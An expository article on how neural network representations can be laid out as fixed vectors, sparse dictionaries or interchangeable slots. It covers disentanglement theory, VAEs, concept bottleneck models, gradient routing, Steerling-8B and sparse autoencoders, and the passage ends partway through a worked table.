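# Fixed-slot representations and unordered sets of features: what the choice means for disentanglement and interpretability

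## Three ways to lay out features in a representation

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. The activations for an input are the network's representation of that input. A later layer can use the fact that a sentence is in French only if the representation encodes that fact. A property that the representation encodes, such as "written in French" or "red", is called a feature.

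*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) set the goal of disentangling the factors of variation behind a network's data, which a large literature then took up. Factors of variation are the independent quantities assumed to have generated the data. For a picture of a single object, these might be the object's position, its colour and the lighting. A representation is disentangled if separate parts of it encode separate factors, so that moving the object changes some numbers and repainting it changes others.

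In ordinary networks, a neuron (an individual activation in a layer) sometimes responds to one recognisable thing, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They instead treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present to degree $x_i$, the layer's activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ The standard example comes from networks that turn words into vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Directions need not be at right angles, so a layer can use overlapping directions to encode more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

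To find the features, researchers train a model that outputs a code, a second list of numbers that they hope will be easier to interpret. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent, whether or not it means anything to a person. Many papers use "feature" for both the coordinate and the property, which is confusing when a latent encodes nothing recognisable. The code can have one of several formats, and the format determines much of what people can later learn from it.

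### One scene, three codes

The example in the table is a picture with a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right. The words stand for numbers, and the weights in the middle row are invented.

| Format | The scene as a code |
|---|---|
| Fixed vector | (red, circle, left, blue, square, right) |
| Sparse dictionary | red 0.9, circle 0.7, left 0.5, blue 0.8, square 0.6, right 0.5; all other entries 0 |
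| Two interchangeable slots | {(red, circle, left), (blue, square, right)} |

In the fixed vector, each index has a set role, so entry 4 is the colour of the second object in every picture. Zero in entry 4 is a point on the colour scale (on a scale of hues it might be pure red), so it does not mean that the colour is missing. If the blue square is removed, entries 4 to 6 still contain numbers, and a designer who wants the code to express "there is no second object" has to add an entry for that. The red of entry 1 and the red of entry 4 are also separate latents, and nothing in the format makes them comparable. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a long review of how networks represent objects, similarly criticises ordinary networks that learn separate features for each object, because those features lack a common format.

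In a sparse dictionary, each index is an arbitrary label for one of very many features, and it refers to the same feature on every input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn a dictionary by reconstructing activations from a few active latents. Latent 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs.

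Here an empty entry does mean absence, or at least inactivity. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 latents, and on an average token (a word or a piece of one) fewer than 300 of them, or under one in 100,000, were non-zero. These form the active set. But about 65% of the latents in that dictionary stayed at zero throughout a sample of ten million tokens, and a zero from one of these "dead" latents gives no information about the input. The list of active features in the example also omits which colour goes with which shape.

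When slots are interchangeable, a slot's index has no meaning. Each slot is a small vector that can hold any object, and the decoder, the part of the model that turns the code back into a picture, draws the same scene if the two slots are swapped. The entries within a slot can still have roles. If the first entry is colour in one slot, it is colour in the other, which makes the two objects easy to compare. A model with five slots has three left over for this scene. Filling them with zeros does not mark them as empty, because a zero in a slot still represents a colour or a position. One remedy is to add an entry that indicates whether the slot holds an object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* notes such a presence entry in three models, SPAIR, SPACE and SCALOR, all of which tie each slot to a place in the image.

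As those three models show, the word "slot" covers more than one design. The review reserves the name "instance slots" for the interchangeable kind, which are not tied to particular content or order. If each slot is tied to a region of the image, an object that moves far enough changes slots. If each slot is tied to a category of object, the model cannot represent two objects of the same category. In both cases the slot's index carries information, and in that respect the code behaves like a fixed vector with one block per region or category.

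### Two meanings of "unordered"

People call both dictionaries and slots unordered but mean different things by it. Here $z(x)$ is the code of input $x$, $D$ is the decoder, and $P$ is a permutation, or reordering, of entries.

A model has relabelling symmetry if someone can choose one $P$, apply it to the code of every input, change the decoder to match, and get a model that is just as good. It is the freedom to renumber the latents once. Exchange symmetry is much stronger. It allows a different shuffle $P_x$ for each input, with the decoder left exactly as it was:

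$$D(P_x\, z(x)) = D(z(x)).$$

For slots, $P_x$ moves whole slots and leaves the entries inside them alone.

A trained dictionary has relabelling symmetry because it rebuilds the activations as $b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, and the terms of a sum can come in any order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists the arbitrary order of the directions among the reasons a dictionary is not unique. But a dictionary lacks exchange symmetry, because each activation has to stay with its own direction. If someone swaps the entries for "red" and "Golden Gate Bridge" on the example scene only, the decoder adds the bridge direction with weight 0.9 and the reconstruction is wrong. The representation is formally a fixed vector, extremely long and nearly all zeros, and it looks like a set mainly because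 people write down only the nonzero entries.

The order of entries in a short fixed vector is also arbitrary when a model learns the vector without labels. In *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023) count latents as disentangled if a method recovers the true ones up to a permutation and a separate transformation of each. Colour may end up in entry 1 after one training run and in entry 5 after another, and both results are correct. Identifying which entry holds which feature requires outside information, such as a human label for each dimension.

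Interchangeable slots have both symmetries. The slots can swap positions on any input, and a designer can renumber the entries inside a slot if the same renumbering applies to every slot and every input. Calling a code "unordered" therefore does not identify its format, because all three formats can come in arbitrary order. It is more useful to specify whether the order may change from one input to the next.

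The difference matters in practice because pictures of several objects have exchange symmetry whether or not the code does. If an image contains four balls, none of them is inherently the first. A rule such as "the red object goes first" can order the red circle and the blue square, but it fails on a picture of two identical blue balls, where two different vectors describe exactly the same pixels. Mansouri and colleagues point out that most proofs in this area assume that different codes always produce different images. They tested a method backed by such a proof. The recovered latents correlated almost perfectly with the true ones when colour identified each ball, but when the colours were random, the correlation score could not exceed $1/k$ for $k$ balls.

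They also describe a geometric obstacle. If identical balls are arranged so that a quarter turn leaves the picture unchanged, the network must give it the same code before and after the turn, even though every ball has moved to its neighbour's place. At some point during a smooth rotation, the entries responsible for one ball must therefore jump to another. A fixed vector cannot avoid this jump, and neural networks are poor at learning discontinuous functions.

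Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, make a closely related distinction between global and local disentanglement for models with a fixed vector. Their example has two balls with coordinates $(x^1, y^1, x^2, y^2)$, one block of two entries per ball. Disentanglement is global if a single permutation matches learned blocks to true blocks for all inputs. It is local if the matching can differ between inputs, so that a block may track one ball in some pictures and the other ball in others. This can happen when the training pictures fall into separate groups with no continuous path between them. To prevent it, they require a connected set of training configurations and a decoder for each block that never produces the same output from two different values. They acknowledge that their theory does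 not cover scenes with indistinguishable objects. In their setting, a changing permutation is therefore a defect that suitable data can prevent, whereas with identical objects it comes from the scene itself.

### What "importance" can mean

Each format can attach learned weights to features, but calling a feature with a large weight "important" is ambiguous, because people use the word for at least five quantities. Activation size is how strongly a feature is active on one input, such as the 0.9 for red. Presence is whether a feature or an object is there. Frequency of use is the share of inputs on which a latent is non-zero. Place in an order is a rank that some training methods impose, so that the earliest latents carry the most information. Causal effect is how much the network's output changes when someone alters the feature.

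Even comparing activation sizes across latents requires a convention, because halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of the latent's direction and report the product.

Activation size and frequency can easily disagree with causal effect, and a formula that Zhao gives makes it plain why. For small changes in the latents $z_j$, an output score $y$ changes by approximately

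$$\Delta y \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta z_j.$$

Removing a latent changes the score by roughly its activation times the score's derivative with respect to that activation. One latent might be active on nine tokens in ten, typically at a value of 5, but in a direction that later layers barely use, so that its derivative is 0.001. Removing it changes the score by about 0.005. Another might be active on one token in a million, at a value of 1, with a derivative of 3, so removing it where it is active changes the score by about 3. The first latent ranks higher by frequency or activation size, but the second ranks higher by causal effect on the tokens where each is active.

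The numbers are made up and the formula is only a local approximation, so testing a latent's effect requires setting it to zero and running the network again. Templeton and colleagues say their method could mislead if a feature's activation pattern does not match its downstream effects, though they had seen no evidence of this. Zhao is more cautious, warning that a dictionary can be sparse and appealing to read yet play no part in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

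Elhage and colleagues use "importance" in another sense, to mean a weight that the experimenter puts on each feature's error during training. They set this weight separately from how often the feature occurs. The network does not learn it, but it strongly influences which features the network keeps.

### How many features to expect

The choice of format reflects a guess about how many features there are. According to Templeton and colleagues, researchers on disentanglement generally assume at most as many features as the representation has dimensions, while those who use dictionary learning assume more. Lachapelle and colleagues, for example, assume in their proofs about disentanglement that the learned code has exactly as many dimensions as there are true factors. The two views were once closer. In 2012 Bengio and colleagues listed, among the assumptions that could help a learner, both that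 several underlying factors generate the data and that only a small fraction of the possible factors is relevant to any one observation.

That kind of sparsity makes the larger number possible. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them, with training weights that fell steadily from the first feature to the last. When all the features were always active, the network kept the five with the largest weights, at right angles to one another, and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it represented more than five. It first placed low-weight features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then used more complicated arrangements. A version without the final nonlinear step never kept more than five.

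The reason is a matter of arithmetic, which Zhao sets out. Give every direction length 1, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine of the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. Projecting the squeezed vector onto the direction of feature $i$ then gives the reading

$$r_i = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij}\,x_j,$$

the true value plus interference from whatever else is active. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative offset, followed by a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove a false reading of that size. Two active neighbours produce 0.62, which is harder to remove, but rare features are seldom active together.

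When there are more features than dimensions, the original space doesn't have enough axes to give each feature its own. A dictionary solves this by having more latents than the layer has activations. Whether the extra latents are needed depends on the data. A short fixed vector suits features like an object's orientation and lighting, which are few and nearly always relevant. A language model, however, has information about a great many people whose names each appear, Elhage and colleagues estimate, in fewer than one in a million tokens.

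The evidence that large models use superposition is less direct than the evidence from small ones. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks whose true features they had chosen, and they were unsure how much would carry over to large models. Templeton and colleagues call the theory useful in practice but not much tested. They also think it quite likely that their dictionaries, which have up to 34 million latents, are orders of magnitude too small to cover all the model's features. If so, a feature can be missing from the active set simply because the dictionary has no entry for it.

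## How fixed dimensions get their roles

The entries of a short fixed vector can acquire their roles during training without human labels, or a designer can choose the roles in advance and train the network to use them. Most disentanglement research in the late 2010s tried the first approach, usually with variational autoencoders.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks: an encoder that compresses an input $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, known as the posterior. For each latent $j$ it gives a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. Training maximises the average over the data of

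$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ and a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, in which every latent is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The original VAE has $\beta = 1$, and the beta-VAE, introduced in 2017, uses a larger value. For Gaussians the penalty works out to

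$$\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

The penalty is zero for a latent with mean 0 and variance 1 on every input, but such a latent is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. The penalty grows as the mean moves away from 0 or the variance shrinks, so it effectively discourages latents from carrying information, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Trained VAEs typically leave some latents as noise for every input and use the rest.

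Those remaining latents sometimes have recognisable roles. One beta-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities had a latent that changed the direction a face was pointing and little else. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, pointed out that this is surprising. Suppose the ideal code for a face is (angle, skin brightness, hair length). If someone rotates this space, the new first entry might be 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The rotated code has the same information, and a decoder that starts by undoing the rotation reconstructs the face equally well. Rotation doesn't change the prior either. If the encoder could output any Gaussian, the objective would score the readable code and the scrambled one equally.

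In practice, programmers restrict the encoder to a separate variance for each latent, with no correlations between them. They presumably chose this restriction, called a diagonal posterior, for computational convenience. Rolínek and colleagues showed that it makes the training objective favor some rotations of the latents over others.

Their worked example has two latents, $x$ and $y$, and a decoder that outputs the three numbers $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. The encoder adds independent noise to each latent, with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$. The average squared error that the noise causes is

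$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2.$$

The penalty contains $-\log\sigma_x^2-\log\sigma_y^2$, so in effect it limits how small the product of the two variances can be. If that product is 1, the error is lowest, at about 24.5, when $x$ is precise and $y$ is noisy. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees changes the error to $30.5\,\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\,\sigma_y^2$, which cannot go below about 52.4 under the same limit. The rotated code carries the same information, but its minimum error is more than double because both latents now have a large effect on the output, so neither can be noisy without adding a lot of error.

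The minimum depends on the product of the lengths of two vectors, each describing how the output changes with one latent. That product is smallest when the vectors are at right angles. In the example they are nearly perpendicular, and a slightly different rotation would reduce the error to about 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear decoders, where the vectors are the columns of the Jacobian, the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at a given code. Locally, the VAE behaves like principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

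They tested the explanation by removing the restriction to a diagonal posterior. On dSprites, a standard set of small images of simple shapes, a beta-VAE with a diagonal posterior had an average disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version whose posterior could be any Gaussian scored 0.12, and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.09. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) later found, similarly, that disentanglement rose with $\beta$ when the posterior was diagonal but did not show that trend when it was unrestricted.

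A score of 0.33 is still not high, and the mechanism selects directions by how they change the picture, which may not match the factors that generated it. It can also fail to select any directions. If a picture contains one round dot, moving the dot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions. Every rotation of those two latents then gives the same loss, so the mechanism does not single out horizontal and vertical over the two diagonals.

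### Why data alone cannot settle the roles

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem goes well beyond VAEs. The argument is easiest to follow with Gaussians. Let $z_1$ be the colour of an object and $z_2$ its position, both independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. Now define

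$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new latents are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, but each is an equal mixture of colour and position. A decoder that reverses the rotation before drawing produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. No method can therefore determine from the pictures alone whether colour and position or the two mixtures generated them.

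The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a density. Its proof converts each factor into its percentile, converts the percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, rotates, and then reverses both conversions:

$$f = g^{-1}\circ h^{-1}\circ A\circ h\circ g,$$

where $g$ computes percentiles, $h$ turns them into Gaussian values, and $A$ is a rotation-like matrix with no zero entries. Take an object at the 84th percentile for colour and the 50th for position. Its Gaussian values are about 1 and 0, a 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.71 and 0.71, and the object ends up at the 76th percentile on both new latents. Every new latent depends on every original factor, yet the distribution of the latents is unchanged. There are infinitely many suitable matrices $A$, so there are infinitely many entangled descriptions of the same data.

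A VAE can still find the true factors, but only when an assumption built into the model, such as the diagonal posterior, happens to suit the data.

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the assumptions of the time worked. They took six methods, all VAEs with a modified or added penalty, and trained each on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per setting. That came to more than 12,000 models, all with ten latents and the same architecture. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. In many cases, a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

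Seeds would matter less if researchers could identify the good runs, but measuring disentanglement requires the true factors, which an unsupervised method lacks. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify these runs. The team also tried transferring settings from labelled data. When the best setting for one seed was reused with another seed on the same dataset and disentanglement score, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the score was different as well.

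They also found no reliable sign that more disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees independent single observations, and several groups have got around it by changing that assumption. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), a follow-up paper, uses pairs of images that share some factors. Suppose two images have the same colour, 1, but positions 0 and 2. Only one entry of the true code changes between them, but the 45-degree mixture goes from (0.71, 0.71) to (−0.71, 2.12), so both of its entries change. Requiring some latents to stay the same within each pair therefore rules out the mixture. Under the paper's assumptions, any model that matches the distribution of pairs has to be disentangled, up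 to the order of the latents and a separate transformation of each.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out which kinds of partial information are enough for disentanglement. They considered labels for a few factors, pairs known to match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) instead uses a second observed variable, such as the time at which a video frame was recorded, and lets the prior depend on it. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses no labels and bases an identifiability result on the assumption that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions. A diagonal posterior encourages the same orthogonality, but here it is an explicit assumption about the data, which real data may not satisfy.

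### Unseen combinations

One hope for disentanglement was that a model with separate entries for shape and position would handle combinations missing from its training data. For example, a model trained on squares only on the left of the picture and other shapes on the right should be able to represent a square on the right.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this with models that were much better disentangled than an ordinary VAE. They gave each model two images and an instruction to copy one property, such as shape, from one image to the other. Only one property changed at a time, which strongly encouraged the models to use separate latents, and the models they examined typically had alignment scores above 0.95. In dSprites, they withheld every square on the right half of the image but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In another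 dataset, they withheld pill shapes in the blue and purple half of the colour range.

The models failed on the withheld images, typically drawing an object in the correct place but with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square. The decoder had never drawn that combination, which may explain part of the failure, but the encoders failed too. They placed the unseen squares in regions of the latent space that overlapped with the codes for familiar images. Montero and colleagues then dropped the decoder and trained encoders to output the true factors directly, so that the code was disentangled by construction, but these encoders made the same kind of error.

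Earlier studies had reported successes, and the paper explains the conflict convincingly. Floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each factor from its own part of the image. When Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of these colours, the models generalised well to them. Shape and position, however, jointly determine the same pixels, so a network has to learn how the two interact. For example, a decoder that had performed well in earlier work generalised to unseen positions when the only shape was a circle, but failed once the data contained both triangles and squares.

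Later work suggests that a disentangled code is not enough for a network to generalise to new combinations. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that later layers overwrote the code with memorised training examples, which the networks superposed when given new combinations. Networks that were forced during training to render the separate latents did generalise, and needed little data. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear, with interacting factors as the hard case.

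Some evidence does link disentanglement to better generalization. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites a study of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unfamiliar pairings of attribute and object. The paper also argues that a model with perfect performance on such tasks must have a representation that splits linearly into one part per concept. This is compatible with the failures above, because such a representation could be necessary without being sufficient.

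### Assigning roles with labels

If people already know which features they want, they can avoid the identifiability problem by labelling them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. One network turns an input $x$ into a list of concept scores $c$, and another predicts the answer $y$ from the scores alone:

$$x \longrightarrow c \longrightarrow y.$$

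The training data include the final answer and a human label for every concept. One loss compares the scores with the concept labels, and another compares the prediction with the correct answer. If the labels assign "webbed feet" to entry 3, swapping entries 3 and 4 during training would increase the loss, so the order is no longer arbitrary.

The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept by hand. Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows a gull, using invented weights:

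$$\text{score} = 3\times\text{webbed feet} + 1\times\text{white breast} - 2\times\text{hooked bill} - 1.5.$$

The bird is standing in water, and the network outputs 0.2 for webbed feet, 0.9 for white breast and 0.1 for hooked bill. The total is −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 45%, so the model classifies the bird as "not a gull". A birdwatcher who knows that the feet are webbed changes 0.2 to 1, which raises the total to 2.2 and the probability to 90%. The birdwatcher can make this correction without retraining the model or knowing how the network processes pixels.

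This works only if the entry for webbed feet encodes only webbed feet. Suppose a photograph taken at sea is more likely to show a gull, but "at sea" is not among the concepts. The first network can output 0.95 for webbed feet when there is sea in the background and 0.85 when there isn't. Both count as "yes", so the concept accuracy stays the same, but the second network can learn to use the difference. This is called leakage. If the birdwatcher then sets the score to 1, the correction also erases the hidden information about the sea, so its effect on the prediction can't be explained by webbed feet alone.

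The risk depends on how the two networks are trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three procedures. In joint training, the networks learn together, and correcting errors in the final answer can directly add extra information to the scores. In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the second network then learns from its scores. Researchers found leakage here too, possibly because the concept network's score for a bird's feet may depend on the background. In independent training, the second network learns from the true labels, which are all 0 or 1, so it cannot learn to use extra information in the scores' decimals.

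*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted concept $\hat C_i$ leaks information about the answer $Y$ if

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Ordinary accuracy does not reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy and different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information that the concepts do not.

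A model can have low leakage and still be hard to interpret. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four architectures, with one random seed each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, while a design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Inspecting those concepts would therefore reveal little about why the model gave its answer.

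A strict bottleneck also discards everything its designers forgot to list, which can make the model less accurate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two common remedies. One replaces each single score with a small vector, which can hold more detail. The other adds an unlabelled channel alongside the concepts and trains it to avoid repeating them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defends some leakage, but it also classes an unconstrained side channel as leakage, since the answer can reach the output without passing through a labelled concept.

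### Gradient routing

Labels can also control where a network learns something without specifying what any entry should output. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by changing the training updates. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and uses it to adjust all the parameters. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. In most of the paper's applications, the mask contains only zeros and ones.

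Imagine a layer with two blocks of activations, where the designer wants the first block to specialise in French. On French sentences the mask is $(1, 0)$. If the gradients for the two blocks are 0.4 and −0.3, the masked gradients are 0.4 and 0, so the error signal that passes through this layer can adjust only the parameters behind the first block. For a layer with activations $a$ and mask $m$, a programmer can write

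$$a' = m\odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and "stop" keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to $a$, so the network's output on that sentence is exactly what it would have been without the mask. Only the learning changes.

This requires much less labelling than a concept bottleneck. The designer needs to know which sentences are French, but not what number each entry should take. However, the designer also knows less about the result. The first block receives the updates from French sentences, but it might encode French grammar, French place names or both. The second block may still be useful for French despite the mask, because it can learn shared features, such as punctuation or Latin word roots, from sentences in other languages.

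### Language models with labelled concepts

Concept bottlenecks were first used with images and tabular data. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, observes that researchers have only recently started to design the core structure of language models around concepts. One difficulty is that text can be about almost anything, so a language model needs many more concepts than a model that identifies birds, for which a dozen labels may be enough.

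*Concept Layers* (2025) inserts a layer into an existing language model. The layer projects the model's internal vector into a space where each dimension measures how closely the text relates to one named concept, and computation then continues through the original network. The method needs no dataset of concept labels and adds no learned parameters, and the paper claims to maintain performance and agreement with the original model.

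Guide Labs, an AI company, trained Steerling-8B with concepts from the start. The model has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). To get labels, the researchers extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to assign those concepts to passages. That model labelled more than a trillion tokens.

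Steerling's concepts come in just before the final layer, which scores each possible token. At that point an ordinary transformer has a vector $h$. Steerling splits it into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each $k_i$ is the activation of a labelled concept, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model has learned for it. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding activations and directions for concepts without labels, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each candidate token is a sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual.

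Each label applies to a whole passage, but each activation belongs to a single token, so training combines the token activations into the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage, $1-\prod_t(1-k_{i,t})$. The loss compares this probability with the passage's label. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is $1 - 0.9\times0.8\times0.5 = 0.64$.

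The unlabelled part handles concepts that nobody listed. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 100,000 of them, three times as many as the labelled ones. During training, they learn to reconstruct what is left of $h$ after the correct labelled concepts are subtracted. A penalty discourages correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts, but it measures only linear dependence, so nonlinear duplication can survive. Guide Labs argues that activations can be split up in infinitely many ways and that methods applied after training cannot fully resolve the ambiguity. Labels reduce this ambiguity for the 33,000 listed concepts, but the unlabelled concepts get their roles without that help, so much of the argument applies to them too.

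The split is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts fail to cover. It would be exact even if the concept activations were random, so the exactness that Madsen and colleagues emphasise is weaker evidence than it sounds. The share of the prediction that goes through the concepts matters more. To increase it, the team randomly drops the residual during training. The team also tracks the share of each token's score that comes from concepts, but this includes unlabelled concepts. If labelled concepts contribute 2 to a score, unlabelled concepts 5 and the residual 1, the concept share is 7/8, but labelled concepts account for only 2/8.

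Leakage is a risk here too, because predicting the next words puts pressure on the activations to carry extra information. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replace predicted concepts with the correct ones during training, as in an independent bottleneck. They always do this at the start but less often later, so the protection is partial. They acknowledge that an activation labelled "sports" could also encode gender. Its numerical contribution would still be right, but its description would be incomplete.

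In *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model, an outside commenter raised the related worry that training activations to match labels might make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This worry seems partly misplaced, since the model adds the concept terms directly to the vector from which the final layer computes its scores. But it adds them after all the transformer layers, so they describe the result of those layers' computation and give little information about how the layers produced it. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

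Guide Labs reports a modest loss in performance. In matched training runs over a thousandfold range of compute, adding concepts changed the scaling trend by a small amount that did not grow with size. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. All of these figures come from the developer. The matched runs are the better evidence, because the other open models also differ from Steerling in their data and training methods. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* announcement also reports that the model beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average, but both date from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much performance a leading model would lose today by adding labelled concepts.

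## How a sparse dictionary turns an input into a set of active features

Guide Labs compiled its 33,000 concepts before training Steerling. Researchers who learn sparse dictionaries usually work in the opposite order. They record a trained network's activations on a large amount of text, then learn a dictionary from those activations without labels. They choose how many latents the dictionary has and how strictly to limit the number active at once. Training the dictionary determines what each latent responds to, and people find this out afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

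### From an activation vector to an active set

Like a VAE, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, but its code is usually much longer than its input and nearly all zeros. Let $x$ be the activations that a language model computes for one token. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, the encoder computes the activation of latent $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

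where $e_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, weighted by these activations, and a constant vector to get the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The factor $\|d_i\|$ is the length of the direction. Without it, the model could lower the penalty just by making activations smaller and directions longer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) omits this factor, so something else has to limit how long the directions can get.

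An L1 penalty, which penalizes total activation, sets small activations to exactly zero. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1 and the best reconstruction would use an activation of $a$. The loss at activation $f$ is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, an ideal activation of 0.3 becomes 0 and an ideal activation of 2 becomes 1.5. A penalty on the square of the activation would give 0.15 and 1, so the latent would stay active in both cases. The L1 penalty also makes large activations too small, which researchers call shrinkage.

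This invented example has three activations and five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every offset is −0.5, and the constant vector is zero. The input is $x = (2, 1, 0)$.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · $x$ | With offset | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recipe | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
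| Legal text | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Poetry | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |

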